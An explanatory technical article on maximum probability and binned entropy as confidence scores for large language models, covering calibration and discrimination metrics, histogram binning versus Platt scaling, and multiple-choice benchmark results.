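# Maximum probability and binned entropy as confidence scores for large language models

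## What is a confidence score, and how is it judged?

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so it is hard to tell them apart from the text alone. But the models also compute a probability for every word they might write next, and anyone with access to those probabilities can turn them into a confidence score with almost no extra computation.

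Two of the simplest confidence scores are maximum probability and binned entropy. Maximum probability is the highest probability the model gives to any answer. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. Binned entropy is the model's accuracy on past questions with similar entropy.

### From text to probabilities

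A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Given the text so far, $x$, the model computes a number for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, $L(y; x)$, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

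$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

If the answer letters A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice question have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, and every other token's probability is negligible, the letters' exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7. A therefore gets 83% of the probability, B 11%, C 4% and D under 2%, so the maximum probability is 0.83. Raising A's logit from 4 to 5 increases the maximum probability to 0.93 without changing the order of the four options.

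The program then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick B about one time in nine here. A setting called the temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Maximum probability needs only one such run, while sampling-based scores need many. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) generated 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence.

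The model's training also matters. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and please users, often using human ratings of its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the probabilities of base models match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice tasks, and that the further training worsens this match even when it improves accuracy. A finding about base models therefore may not hold for the chat models that most people use.

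### What the score is for

One use of a confidence score is to tell people how far to trust an answer, and they seem to need the help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied the gap between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own. According to UC Irvine's summary (2025), people generally overestimate how accurate the answers are.

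The other use of a confidence score is to decide whether the system should answer a question itself. In selective answering, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. It can also pass the question on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic network that hands over to doctors when its confidence is low, and Matta and colleagues mention passing hard questions to a stronger model.

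These uses require different properties of the score. If a screen shows a patient "80%", about 80% of the answers given that score must be correct. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. If a clinic only wants to know which fifth of its cases to send to a doctor, the scores can be on any scale, as long as the doubtful cases get the lowest ones. That requires discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between "absolute" and "relative" confidence.

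### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows: among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right, for every $p$ from 0 to 1. Of a hundred answers at 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this exactly, because few answers share precisely the same confidence. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

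$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and the answers at 0.85 and 0.60 are wrong. Its accuracy is 60% and its mean confidence is 82%. With all five answers in one bin, the gap between the two is 22 percentage points, so the model is overconfident on average.

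With ten bins, each 0.1 wide (a value on a boundary goes into the lower bin), the same five answers give an ECE of 0.32. With one bin per answer, it is 0.36. The single wide bin gave a lower ECE because the right answers' shortfall from 100% cancelled part of the wrong answers' excess over 0%. In *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) warn that bins that are too large make calibration look better than it is, while bins that are too small make it look worse. They call the fair choice of size a major unsolved issue. They prefer bins with equal numbers of answers, since language-processing models tend to produce confidences near 0 or 1, and equal-width bins leave too few cases in the middle for a stable estimate. Real tests use hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

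The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

For the five answers this is (0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.7225 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 5, or 0.227. Lower is better, and the confident error at 0.85 accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Nguyen and O'Connor show that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and the true accuracy at that confidence. The refinement part is the average of $p_q(1 - p_q)$, where $p_q$ is the accuracy among answers with confidence $q$. It shrinks as the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones more cleanly. A poor Brier score alone therefore does not show whether calibration or refinement is at fault.

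### Measuring discrimination

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

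The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them. In the sixth, the right answer has a confidence of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.85. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all by 0.2 would not change it.

Selective answering has its own pair of measures. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, define coverage as the share of questions the system answers and risk as the error rate among those it answers. Lowering the threshold step by step through the five answers gives this:

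| Lowest confidence answered | Outcome of that answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1/5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 2/5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | right | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 5/5 | 2/5 |

Raising the confidence cutoff does not always lower the error rate. A system with a cutoff of 0.85 instead of 0.80 answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them wrong, because of that one misplaced pair.

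The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the column of risks in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that this area amounts to the plain average of the risks at evenly spaced coverage levels. Here the average is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, or about 0.197. With three right answers out of five, the best possible ranking would score 0.13, and a random order would average 0.40.

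Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average gives confident errors too much weight. In the five-answer case, an error in first place counts towards the risk at every coverage level, and at the lowest level it is the only answer, so it adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, to the sum. An error in last place adds 0.2, less than a tenth as much. Their alternative divides the number of errors by the total number of questions, answered or not, which reduces the ratio to five to one. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets. A small difference in area under the curve is therefore weak evidence that one score is better than another.

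### Why one measure is not enough

The same five answers could be scored in two other ways. Matta and colleagues point to a constant score, which gives every answer the model's overall accuracy, here 0.6. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, describe the opposite case, a model whose confidence is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one.

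| Measure | Original five scores | 0.6 for every answer | 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.227 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.400 | 0.130 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. The 0.9/0.8 score is badly calibrated, since answers scored 0.8 are never right, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate every right answer from every wrong one. It still has the worst Brier score of the three.

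Calibration makes it possible to set a confidence threshold without testing it first. Plaut and colleagues note that if the probabilities are calibrated, a system that answers only above 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of error on each answer. Without calibration, someone has to find the threshold by trying the model on labelled questions (ones whose right answers are known). Even with a well-calibrated score, avoiding errors can mean withholding many right answers. In an illustration from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with such a score has to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

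Comparing models by calibration error can also mislead. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) explains that this error depends on accuracy as well as on how the model assigns confidence. If the 0.9/0.8 model were right 90% of the time instead of 60%, with the same confidence on right and wrong answers as before, its ECE would fall from 0.38 to 0.17. Traub and colleagues observe that the AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it does not depend on how often the model is right.

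Outside researchers mostly have to measure the calibration of current models themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Where the maximum probability baseline comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow designed a system that read printed characters and had a "rejection channel" for doubtful ones, and asked how to minimize errors at a given rejection rate. Chow worked out the general tradeoff between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

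For neural networks the usual reference is Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. They proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline that any cleverer error detector ought to beat. They trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, split the test cases into right and wrong, and measured how well the maximum probability told the two apart:

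| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean maximum probability on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| Photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| Photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| Film review sentiment (IMDB) | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup topics, 15 classes | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
| Reuters news topics, 6 classes | 2.5% | 89% | 77% |
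| Reuters news topics, 40 classes | 7.6% | 91% | 62% |
| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |
| Parts of speech, Twitter | 12.6% | 89% | 69% |

In every test, the confidence scores ranked predictions well, but their values were misleading. When the digit classifier was wrong, its average confidence was still 86%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.

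They also tested whether a low maximum probability would expose inputs unlike anything in the training data, and often it did. The AUROC was 95% for telling scenery photographs from the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 61% for telling weblogs from newspapers using a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. An extra network component that they trained to spot abnormal inputs did better in some of these tests, raising the average AUROC on distorted or foreign speech from 80% to 97%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the maximum-probability baseline as "nontrivial to surpass".

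These were small networks choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about a chatbot. Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored each case by how far its probabilities lay from a uniform distribution. When the number of classes is fixed, this score equals a constant minus the entropy. This score's AUROCs were highly correlated with those of maximum probability.

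## How are maximum probability and binned entropy computed, and how do they differ?

On a multiple-choice question, both scores are computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. For a question with four options, A to D, the evaluator puts the question and options into a prompt that ends with a cue such as "Answer:", runs the model once, and records the next-token probability of each letter. These four probabilities usually sum to less than one because the model also assigns some probability to other continuations, such as "The" or a line break.

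The evaluator can use the four probabilities as they are or renormalise them, which means dividing each one by their sum. For $k$ options with logits $L_1, \dots, L_k$:

$$p_i = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(L_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(L_j)}$$

The second form shows that renormalising amounts to applying the softmax to the option letters alone.

Renormalising the probabilities of the answer letters can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence. Suppose that on one question A has a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters have 0.20 between them, while on another question A has 0.65 and the other three have 0.35. The second question has the higher maximum probability before renormalising, but the first has the higher one afterwards, at 0.75 against 0.65. The missing 0.20 on the first question may only be the probability that the model starts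 a full sentence instead of giving a letter. Entropy is defined for probabilities that sum to one, so the evaluator has to renormalise or count "anything else" as a fifth outcome. The formulas below assume renormalised probabilities.

### Maximum, margin and entropy

Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest and call them $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$. Three scores follow directly:

$$\text{maximum} = p_{(1)} \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

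An option with zero probability contributes nothing to the entropy $H$. With natural logarithms, $H$ is measured in nats and runs from 0 to $\log k$, which is 1.39 nats for four options. High entropy means doubt, so researchers often convert it to the confidence score $1 - H/\log k$. This normalised entropy score is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when the options are equally likely.

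The first row of this table is the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows another conversion of entropy, discussed below.

| Option probabilities | Maximum | Margin | Entropy (nats) | $1 - H/\log k$ | $1/(1+H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
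| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.42 |

### When the rankings differ

With two options, all three scores rank questions identically. If the larger probability is $p$, the margin is $2p - 1$, which rises with $p$. The slope of the entropy is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative when $p$ is above one half, so entropy falls as $p$ rises. The scores therefore have the same AUROC and the same risk-coverage curve on true-or-false questions. Their values still differ, and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, for example, give a maximum probability of 0.90 but a normalised entropy score of 0.53.

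With more options, the two scores can disagree, as in the second and third rows of the table. The third row has a higher maximum (0.55 against 0.50) but also a much higher entropy (1.18 nats against 0.69). If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the top answer would be correct 55% of the time in the third row and 50% in the second, so the maximum ranks the two answers better here. Entropy mostly reflects how many options have nonzero probability, which is four in the third row and two in the second.

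If every option's probability is accurate, the chance that the top answer is right equals its probability, and the other options' probabilities add no information about whether it is right. Entropy can therefore predict errors better than maximum probability only if the model's probabilities are inaccurate and those of the lower-ranked options help reveal that inaccuracy.

The maximum probability $m$ also limits how far the two scores can diverge. When $m$ is at least one half, the entropy is lowest if one other option has all the remaining probability and highest if the other options share it evenly. These extremes differ by $(1-m)\log(k-1)$. For four options, this is 0.55 nats when $m$ is 0.50 but only 0.05 nats when $m$ is 0.95, so the scores disagree mostly on questions with a lower maximum probability. With twelve options, the range is more than twice as wide.

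*Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022) argues for looking beyond the maximum, using an example with ten options. In one case, the top option has probability 0.9 and a single rival has 0.1. In the other, the top option again has 0.9 and the nine others share the rest equally. The maximum is the same in both cases. Yona and colleagues expect higher confidence in the first, because the model is choosing between two definite options, and entropy is indeed lower there (0.33 nats against 0.54). But the margin between the top two options is larger in the second case (0.89 against 0.80), since no single rival comes close. It is not obvious which intuition is right, so this needs testing.

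### Tests of entropy against maximum probability

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared maximum probability and the normalised entropy score on the same option probabilities. Their 421-million-parameter model, Laya, reads a passage and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. It does not write text. Another language model wrote the test items and supplied the labels. Laya was right on 68.8% of the 1,040 items used for this comparison.

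| | Maximum probability | Normalised entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.718 | 0.469 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.072 | 0.307 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.187 | 0.197 |

Ranking the answers at random would give an area of about 0.31, the overall error rate. Both scores therefore ranked the answers much better than chance, with the maximum only slightly ahead. The correlation between the two scores was 0.95. As probabilities, however, the maximum was about right on average, while the entropy score was 22 percentage points too low.

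The size of the gap depended on the type of question. On multiple-choice items with three to five options, Laya was right 68.7% of the time and the mean entropy score was 0.30. On those with twelve options, it was right 72.2% of the time and the mean entropy score was 0.94. The mean maximum probability also rose much more than accuracy did, from 0.63 to 0.95, though less than the entropy score. Dividing by $\log k$ gives entropy the same range for any number of options, but a score of 0.5 still does not mean the same thing for four options as for twelve.

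Yona and colleagues found the opposite for calibration. They used versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to predict the one-to-five-star ratings in Amazon product reviews. The training and test reviews came from different people. Two of the three training methods, IRM and GroupDRO, are meant to help a model cope with such differences between training and test data. The table shows calibration errors measured with equal-size bins and averaged over three training runs. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which Yona and colleagues chose separately for each score.

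| Training method | Maximum | Entropy | Maximum, after temperature scaling | Entropy, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| IRM | 17.1 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GroupDRO | 5.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, binned entropy was better calibrated than maximum probability for all three models. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference and reversed it for one model. The margin's calibration error was about the same as that of maximum probability for the first model, lower for the second and nearly three times as high for the third. After temperature scaling, the margin was the worst calibrated of the three scores for every model.

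Yona and colleagues called entropy's success surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that the normalised entropy score is usually lower than the maximum probability. If the review models were overconfident, as neural networks often are, a lower score would have been closer to their actual accuracy. Laya's maximum probability was already about right on average, so the lower entropy score made its calibration much worse. Overconfidence in the review models would also explain why entropy had little advantage after temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence directly. If this explanation is right, the result shows little about whether entropy carries extra information about errors.

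van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested a chat model, GPT-4o mini, but estimated both scores from repeated answers instead of token probabilities. The questions came from SQuAD, a benchmark in which a short passage contains the answer. For each of 400 passages, van Buuren asked one question with the passage complete, cut short to various lengths or missing, and sampled ten answers each time. The confidence was the share of the most common answer, and the entropy was that of the ten answers' distribution. Ten samples leave plenty of room for the two to differ. Five votes for one answer and five for another give a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. Five votes for one answer and five different alternatives give the same confidence but an entropy of 1.50.

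Entropy tracked accuracy more closely than confidence did. With half of each passage available, entropy explained 24.3% of the variance in accuracy, against 18.6% for confidence. With 30% of the passage the figures were 24.0% and 20.2%, and with 10% they were 24.9% and 21.2%. The differences are modest, and the measures are not independent because van Buuren calculated accuracy, confidence and entropy from the same ten answers. Neither score reveals the error when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. When GPT-4o mini was asked what AFC stands for without the passage about American football, it consistently chose the Asian football body, with an entropy of zero. About 10% of the questions followed this pattern.

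A larger comparison covered more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave them tasks with long outputs that a program can check piece by piece, such as multiplying two matrices, where every entry of the result is right or wrong. An entry can take several tokens, so each score has to combine them. The best way to rank right entries above wrong ones was to add up the log-probabilities of the entry's tokens. This had a significantly higher AUROC than either the mean or the highest token entropy. Like maximum probability, the sum depends only on how probable the model found what it wrote, and ignores how it spread the remaining probability. (The score that Amit and colleagues call "Max Probability" is something else, the highest probability of any token within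 the entry.)

These results give no general reason to prefer entropy for ranking, and they are only indirect evidence of how the scores would compare for a chatbot taking an exam. Khan and Misri, and Yona and colleagues, each calculated both scores from the same option probabilities, as the multiple-choice procedure does, but they used small classifiers to sort tickets and rate reviews.

### Turning entropy into a confidence

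Neither an entropy of 0.60 nats nor the normalised score of 0.57 is the probability of being right. A fixed formula such as $1/(1+H)$ can make entropy look more like a probability, because it equals 1 when the entropy is zero and falls as the entropy rises. But it gives an even split over four options a score of 0.42, although a blind guess among four is right only 25% of the time. The score also depends on the unit of entropy. With base-2 logarithms, the same split has an entropy of 2 bits and a score of 0.33.

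Amit and colleagues tested two conversions that adapt to the data but still need no labels. One rescales the scores so that a value near the lowest becomes 0 and a value near the highest becomes 1, and cuts off anything beyond them. The other subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. An answer with an average score then gets a confidence of 0.5, whether the model is right 40% or 90% of the time. None of these conversions uses how often the model is right, so they can only be well calibrated by luck. They keep the questions in the same order, apart from ties among the cut-off scores, so the AUROC is almost unchanged.

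Binning gets the missing information from labelled questions:

1. Run the model on the labelled questions. For each question $i$, record the entropy $H_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Sort the questions by entropy and cut them into bins. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of entropy. Equal-size bins hold equal numbers of questions.
3. For each bin $B_b$, record the accuracy:

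$$a_b = \frac{1}{|B_b|} \sum_{i \in B_b} y_i$$

4. For a new question, compute the entropy, find the bin it falls into and report that bin's $a_b$ as the confidence.

Unlike the bins in the ECE, which only check finished confidences, these bins produce the confidence.

The same procedure, called histogram binning, works for any score. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, trace it to Zadrozny and Elkan (2001). A theorem in Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Uncertainty in Language Models*, gives a reason to use it with entropy. If accuracy always falls as uncertainty rises, exactly one decreasing function turns uncertainty into perfectly calibrated confidence, and that function is the accuracy at each level of uncertainty. Binning approximates this function with a series of steps.

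Suppose twelve labelled four-option questions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 1.05, 1.20 and 1.30 nats, and the model gets the third, sixth, eighth, ninth, eleventh and twelfth wrong. Three bins of each kind give these confidences:

| Type of bin | Entropy (nats) | Questions | Right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size | below 0.23 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
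| Equal size | 0.23 to 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Equal size | above 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Equal width | below 0.46 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Equal width | 0.46 to 0.92 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Equal width | above 0.92 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

A new question with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 has an entropy of 0.60 nats. Binned entropy gives it a confidence of 0.50 with the equal-size bins and 0.33 with the equal-width bins, while its maximum probability is 0.83. With so few labelled questions, none of these numbers is very reliable.

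### How many labels binning needs

A bin's accuracy is an estimate, and it is less reliable when the bin contains few labelled questions. If the model's true accuracy in a bin is 70%, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 percentage points with 25 labelled questions and about 2 points with 400. Using more bins makes the steps finer but leaves fewer questions in each bin.

Manggala and colleagues derived a guarantee that holds for any data. To keep the error in every bin within 10 percentage points with high probability, they recommend about 300 questions per bin if there are 1,000 labelled questions, which allows only three bins. With 20,000 labelled questions, they recommend about 500 per bin, which allows 40 bins. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, smaller bins are often enough in practice.

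Testing the bins on fresh questions is also important. Khan and Misri applied histogram binning to Laya's maximum probability, with up to eight equal-size bins for each question type. The calibration error was necessarily zero on the questions used to fit the bins, because each confidence was the observed accuracy of its bin. On held-out questions it was 0.059.

### What binning does to the ranking

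All questions in a bin get the same confidence, so binning loses their order within the bin. In the twelve-question example, ranking by the original entropy gives an AUROC of 78%, which drops to 72% with the three equal-size bins, counting each tie as half a win. Selective answering also becomes coarser, because thresholding the binned score allows answering only a third, two thirds or all of the questions. Manggala and colleagues found risk-coverage calculations unreliable for this reason and used another measure.

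Amit and colleagues fitted 5, 10 or 100 equal-width bins for each combination of model, long-form task and prompt type, and tested them on separate data. Binning gave a lower ECE than either label-free conversion, but it reduced the AUROC. The benefit for calibration was clearest late in an answer. The ECE of the unadjusted mean token probability rose from about 0.2 at the start to more than 0.5 near the end. After binning, the ECE started high but fell quickly and stayed much lower for most of the answer.

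Huang and colleagues, in contrast, recommend histogram binning to improve a ranking. To compute their measure, the rank-calibration error, they sort answers by uncertainty into equal-size bins and compare each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by average correctness. They applied histogram binning to semantic entropy, which is entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they scored correctness by overlap with the reference answer, the rank-calibration error fell from 0.059 to 0.026 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and from 0.100 to 0.037 on SQuAD. Binning can reduce the error because, unlike a conversion in which confidence always falls as entropy rises, it can reorder whole groups of answers. If answers with middling entropy turn out to be less accurate than answers with high entropy, binning gives them a lower confidence.

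The two findings are compatible because the rank-calibration error does not penalise ties. Under its definition, a constant score has an error of zero, although its AUROC is 50%. Binning can therefore correct the order of groups while losing the order within them, and both affect the AUROC. If accuracy falls steadily as entropy rises, the groups are already in the right order, so binning only loses the order within them. A system can avoid most of that loss by using the original entropy to decide which questions to answer and the binned value only as the confidence it displays.

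### Whether the bins transfer

The bins are specific to one model and one kind of question. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) sorted questions into ten equal-size bins by the total entropy of a single model's answer, then measured how often teams of agents built on that model were right. For both Llama and Qwen models, the teams' accuracy fell as the entropy rose. But Llama's entropies were mostly between 0 and 100, while Qwen's were mostly between 100 and 1,000, even though the Qwen teams were more accurate. Bins fitted to Llama would therefore put most of Qwen's answers in the highest-entropy bin and give them the lowest confidence.

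Smaller changes also matter. When Khan and Misri converted some of Laya's test items to capital letters, its accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Bins fitted to the maximum probability on the original text reduced the error to 0.169, which was 63% of the improvement from bins fitted to the capitalised text, which reduced it to 0.116.

Differences between question types within one test can be as harmful. Khan and Misri looked for a threshold on Laya's maximum probability that would keep errors to 10%. With a single threshold for all items, Laya answered only 6.9% of them, because the threshold had to be high enough to exclude the overconfident twelve-option answers, and its error rate was still 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each question type, it answered 45.4% of the items with an error rate of 10.3%. Entropy varied even more with the number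 of options, so a single set of entropy bins for mixed questions would probably have the same problem.

### Histogram binning compared with Platt scaling

Platt scaling also learns from labelled questions but fits a smooth curve instead of steps. For an original confidence $c$, the new confidence is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)\right)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the labelled outcomes. With only two numbers to estimate, it needs fewer labels than a set of bins. As long as $a$ is positive, it also keeps the original order and creates no ties. Entropy could take the place of $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ in the formula, but the two comparisons below used other scores.

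Khan and Misri tested histogram binning and Platt scaling on Laya's maximum probability, fitting each question type separately. Before any correction, the average calibration error across question types was 0.143. Over ten random splits of the data into fitting and test sets, histogram binning reduced it to 0.076 on average and Platt scaling to 0.046. A single split could have been misleading, since histogram binning did better in the first one, with an error of 0.059 compared with 0.078 for Platt scaling. Platt scaling needed about 20 labelled items per question type to cut the original error by at least 35%, and histogram binning needed about 40.

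Manggala and colleagues compared the methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They asked two chat models, Mistral and Gemma, to state their confidence either as a phrase or as a number, and measured calibration error within groups of similar questions.

| Model and form of confidence | No correction | Histogram binning | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, phrase | 0.532 | 0.392 | 0.249 |
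| Gemma, phrase | 0.603 | 0.385 | 0.201 |
| Mistral, number | 0.639 | 0.352 | 0.258 |
| Gemma, number | 0.636 | 0.352 | 0.228 |

Platt scaling had lower error than histogram binning in all four cases. Both methods used one correction for the whole benchmark, although error was measured separately for each group of questions. When Manggala and colleagues fitted separate bins for each group, histogram binning's error fell to between 0.17 and 0.23, lower than that of the single Platt curve in three of the four cases.

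## Do models give higher probability to right answers on multiple-choice tests?

Most chat models from 2023 and 2024 gave higher probability to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and the more accurate models usually separated the two better. The main evidence comes from Plaut and colleagues, who tested 14 chat models, 12 open and two from OpenAI, on five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and WinoGrande (deciding which of two people or things a sentence refers to). Each model answered 21,407 questions under two differently worded prompts, for a total of 599,396 responses.

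### Finding the answer in the response

In both prompts, Plaut and colleagues asked for only the letter of the answer, followed by a period. Models sometimes add other words, so the researchers searched each response for the first "A.", "B." and so on. If there was none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option. They then recorded the maximum probability at the token where the search found the answer. The models used greedy decoding, so this was the probability of the token the model wrote. They did not renormalise over the option letters.

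When the search failed, Plaut and colleagues counted the response as wrong and set its confidence to zero. This rule inflates the score, because it ranks a known error last in confidence, but it applied to only 0.3% of responses. It would have mattered more for Falcon 7B, the weakest model, which at first often replied with only a period. Because those errors were trivial to detect, they removed a line break from that model's prompt, which stopped those replies.

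### How well the probabilities ranked the answers

The table shows each model's average over the five benchmarks and two prompts. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column uses the top token's logit (the maximum logit) instead of its probability. OpenAI did not provide logits.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum probability | AUROC, maximum logit |
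|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | – |
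| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | – |

For the ten most accurate models, the AUROC of maximum probability was significantly above 50% in 99 of 100 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. For the other four models, it was significantly above 50% in only 20 of 40. The two prompts gave similar results.

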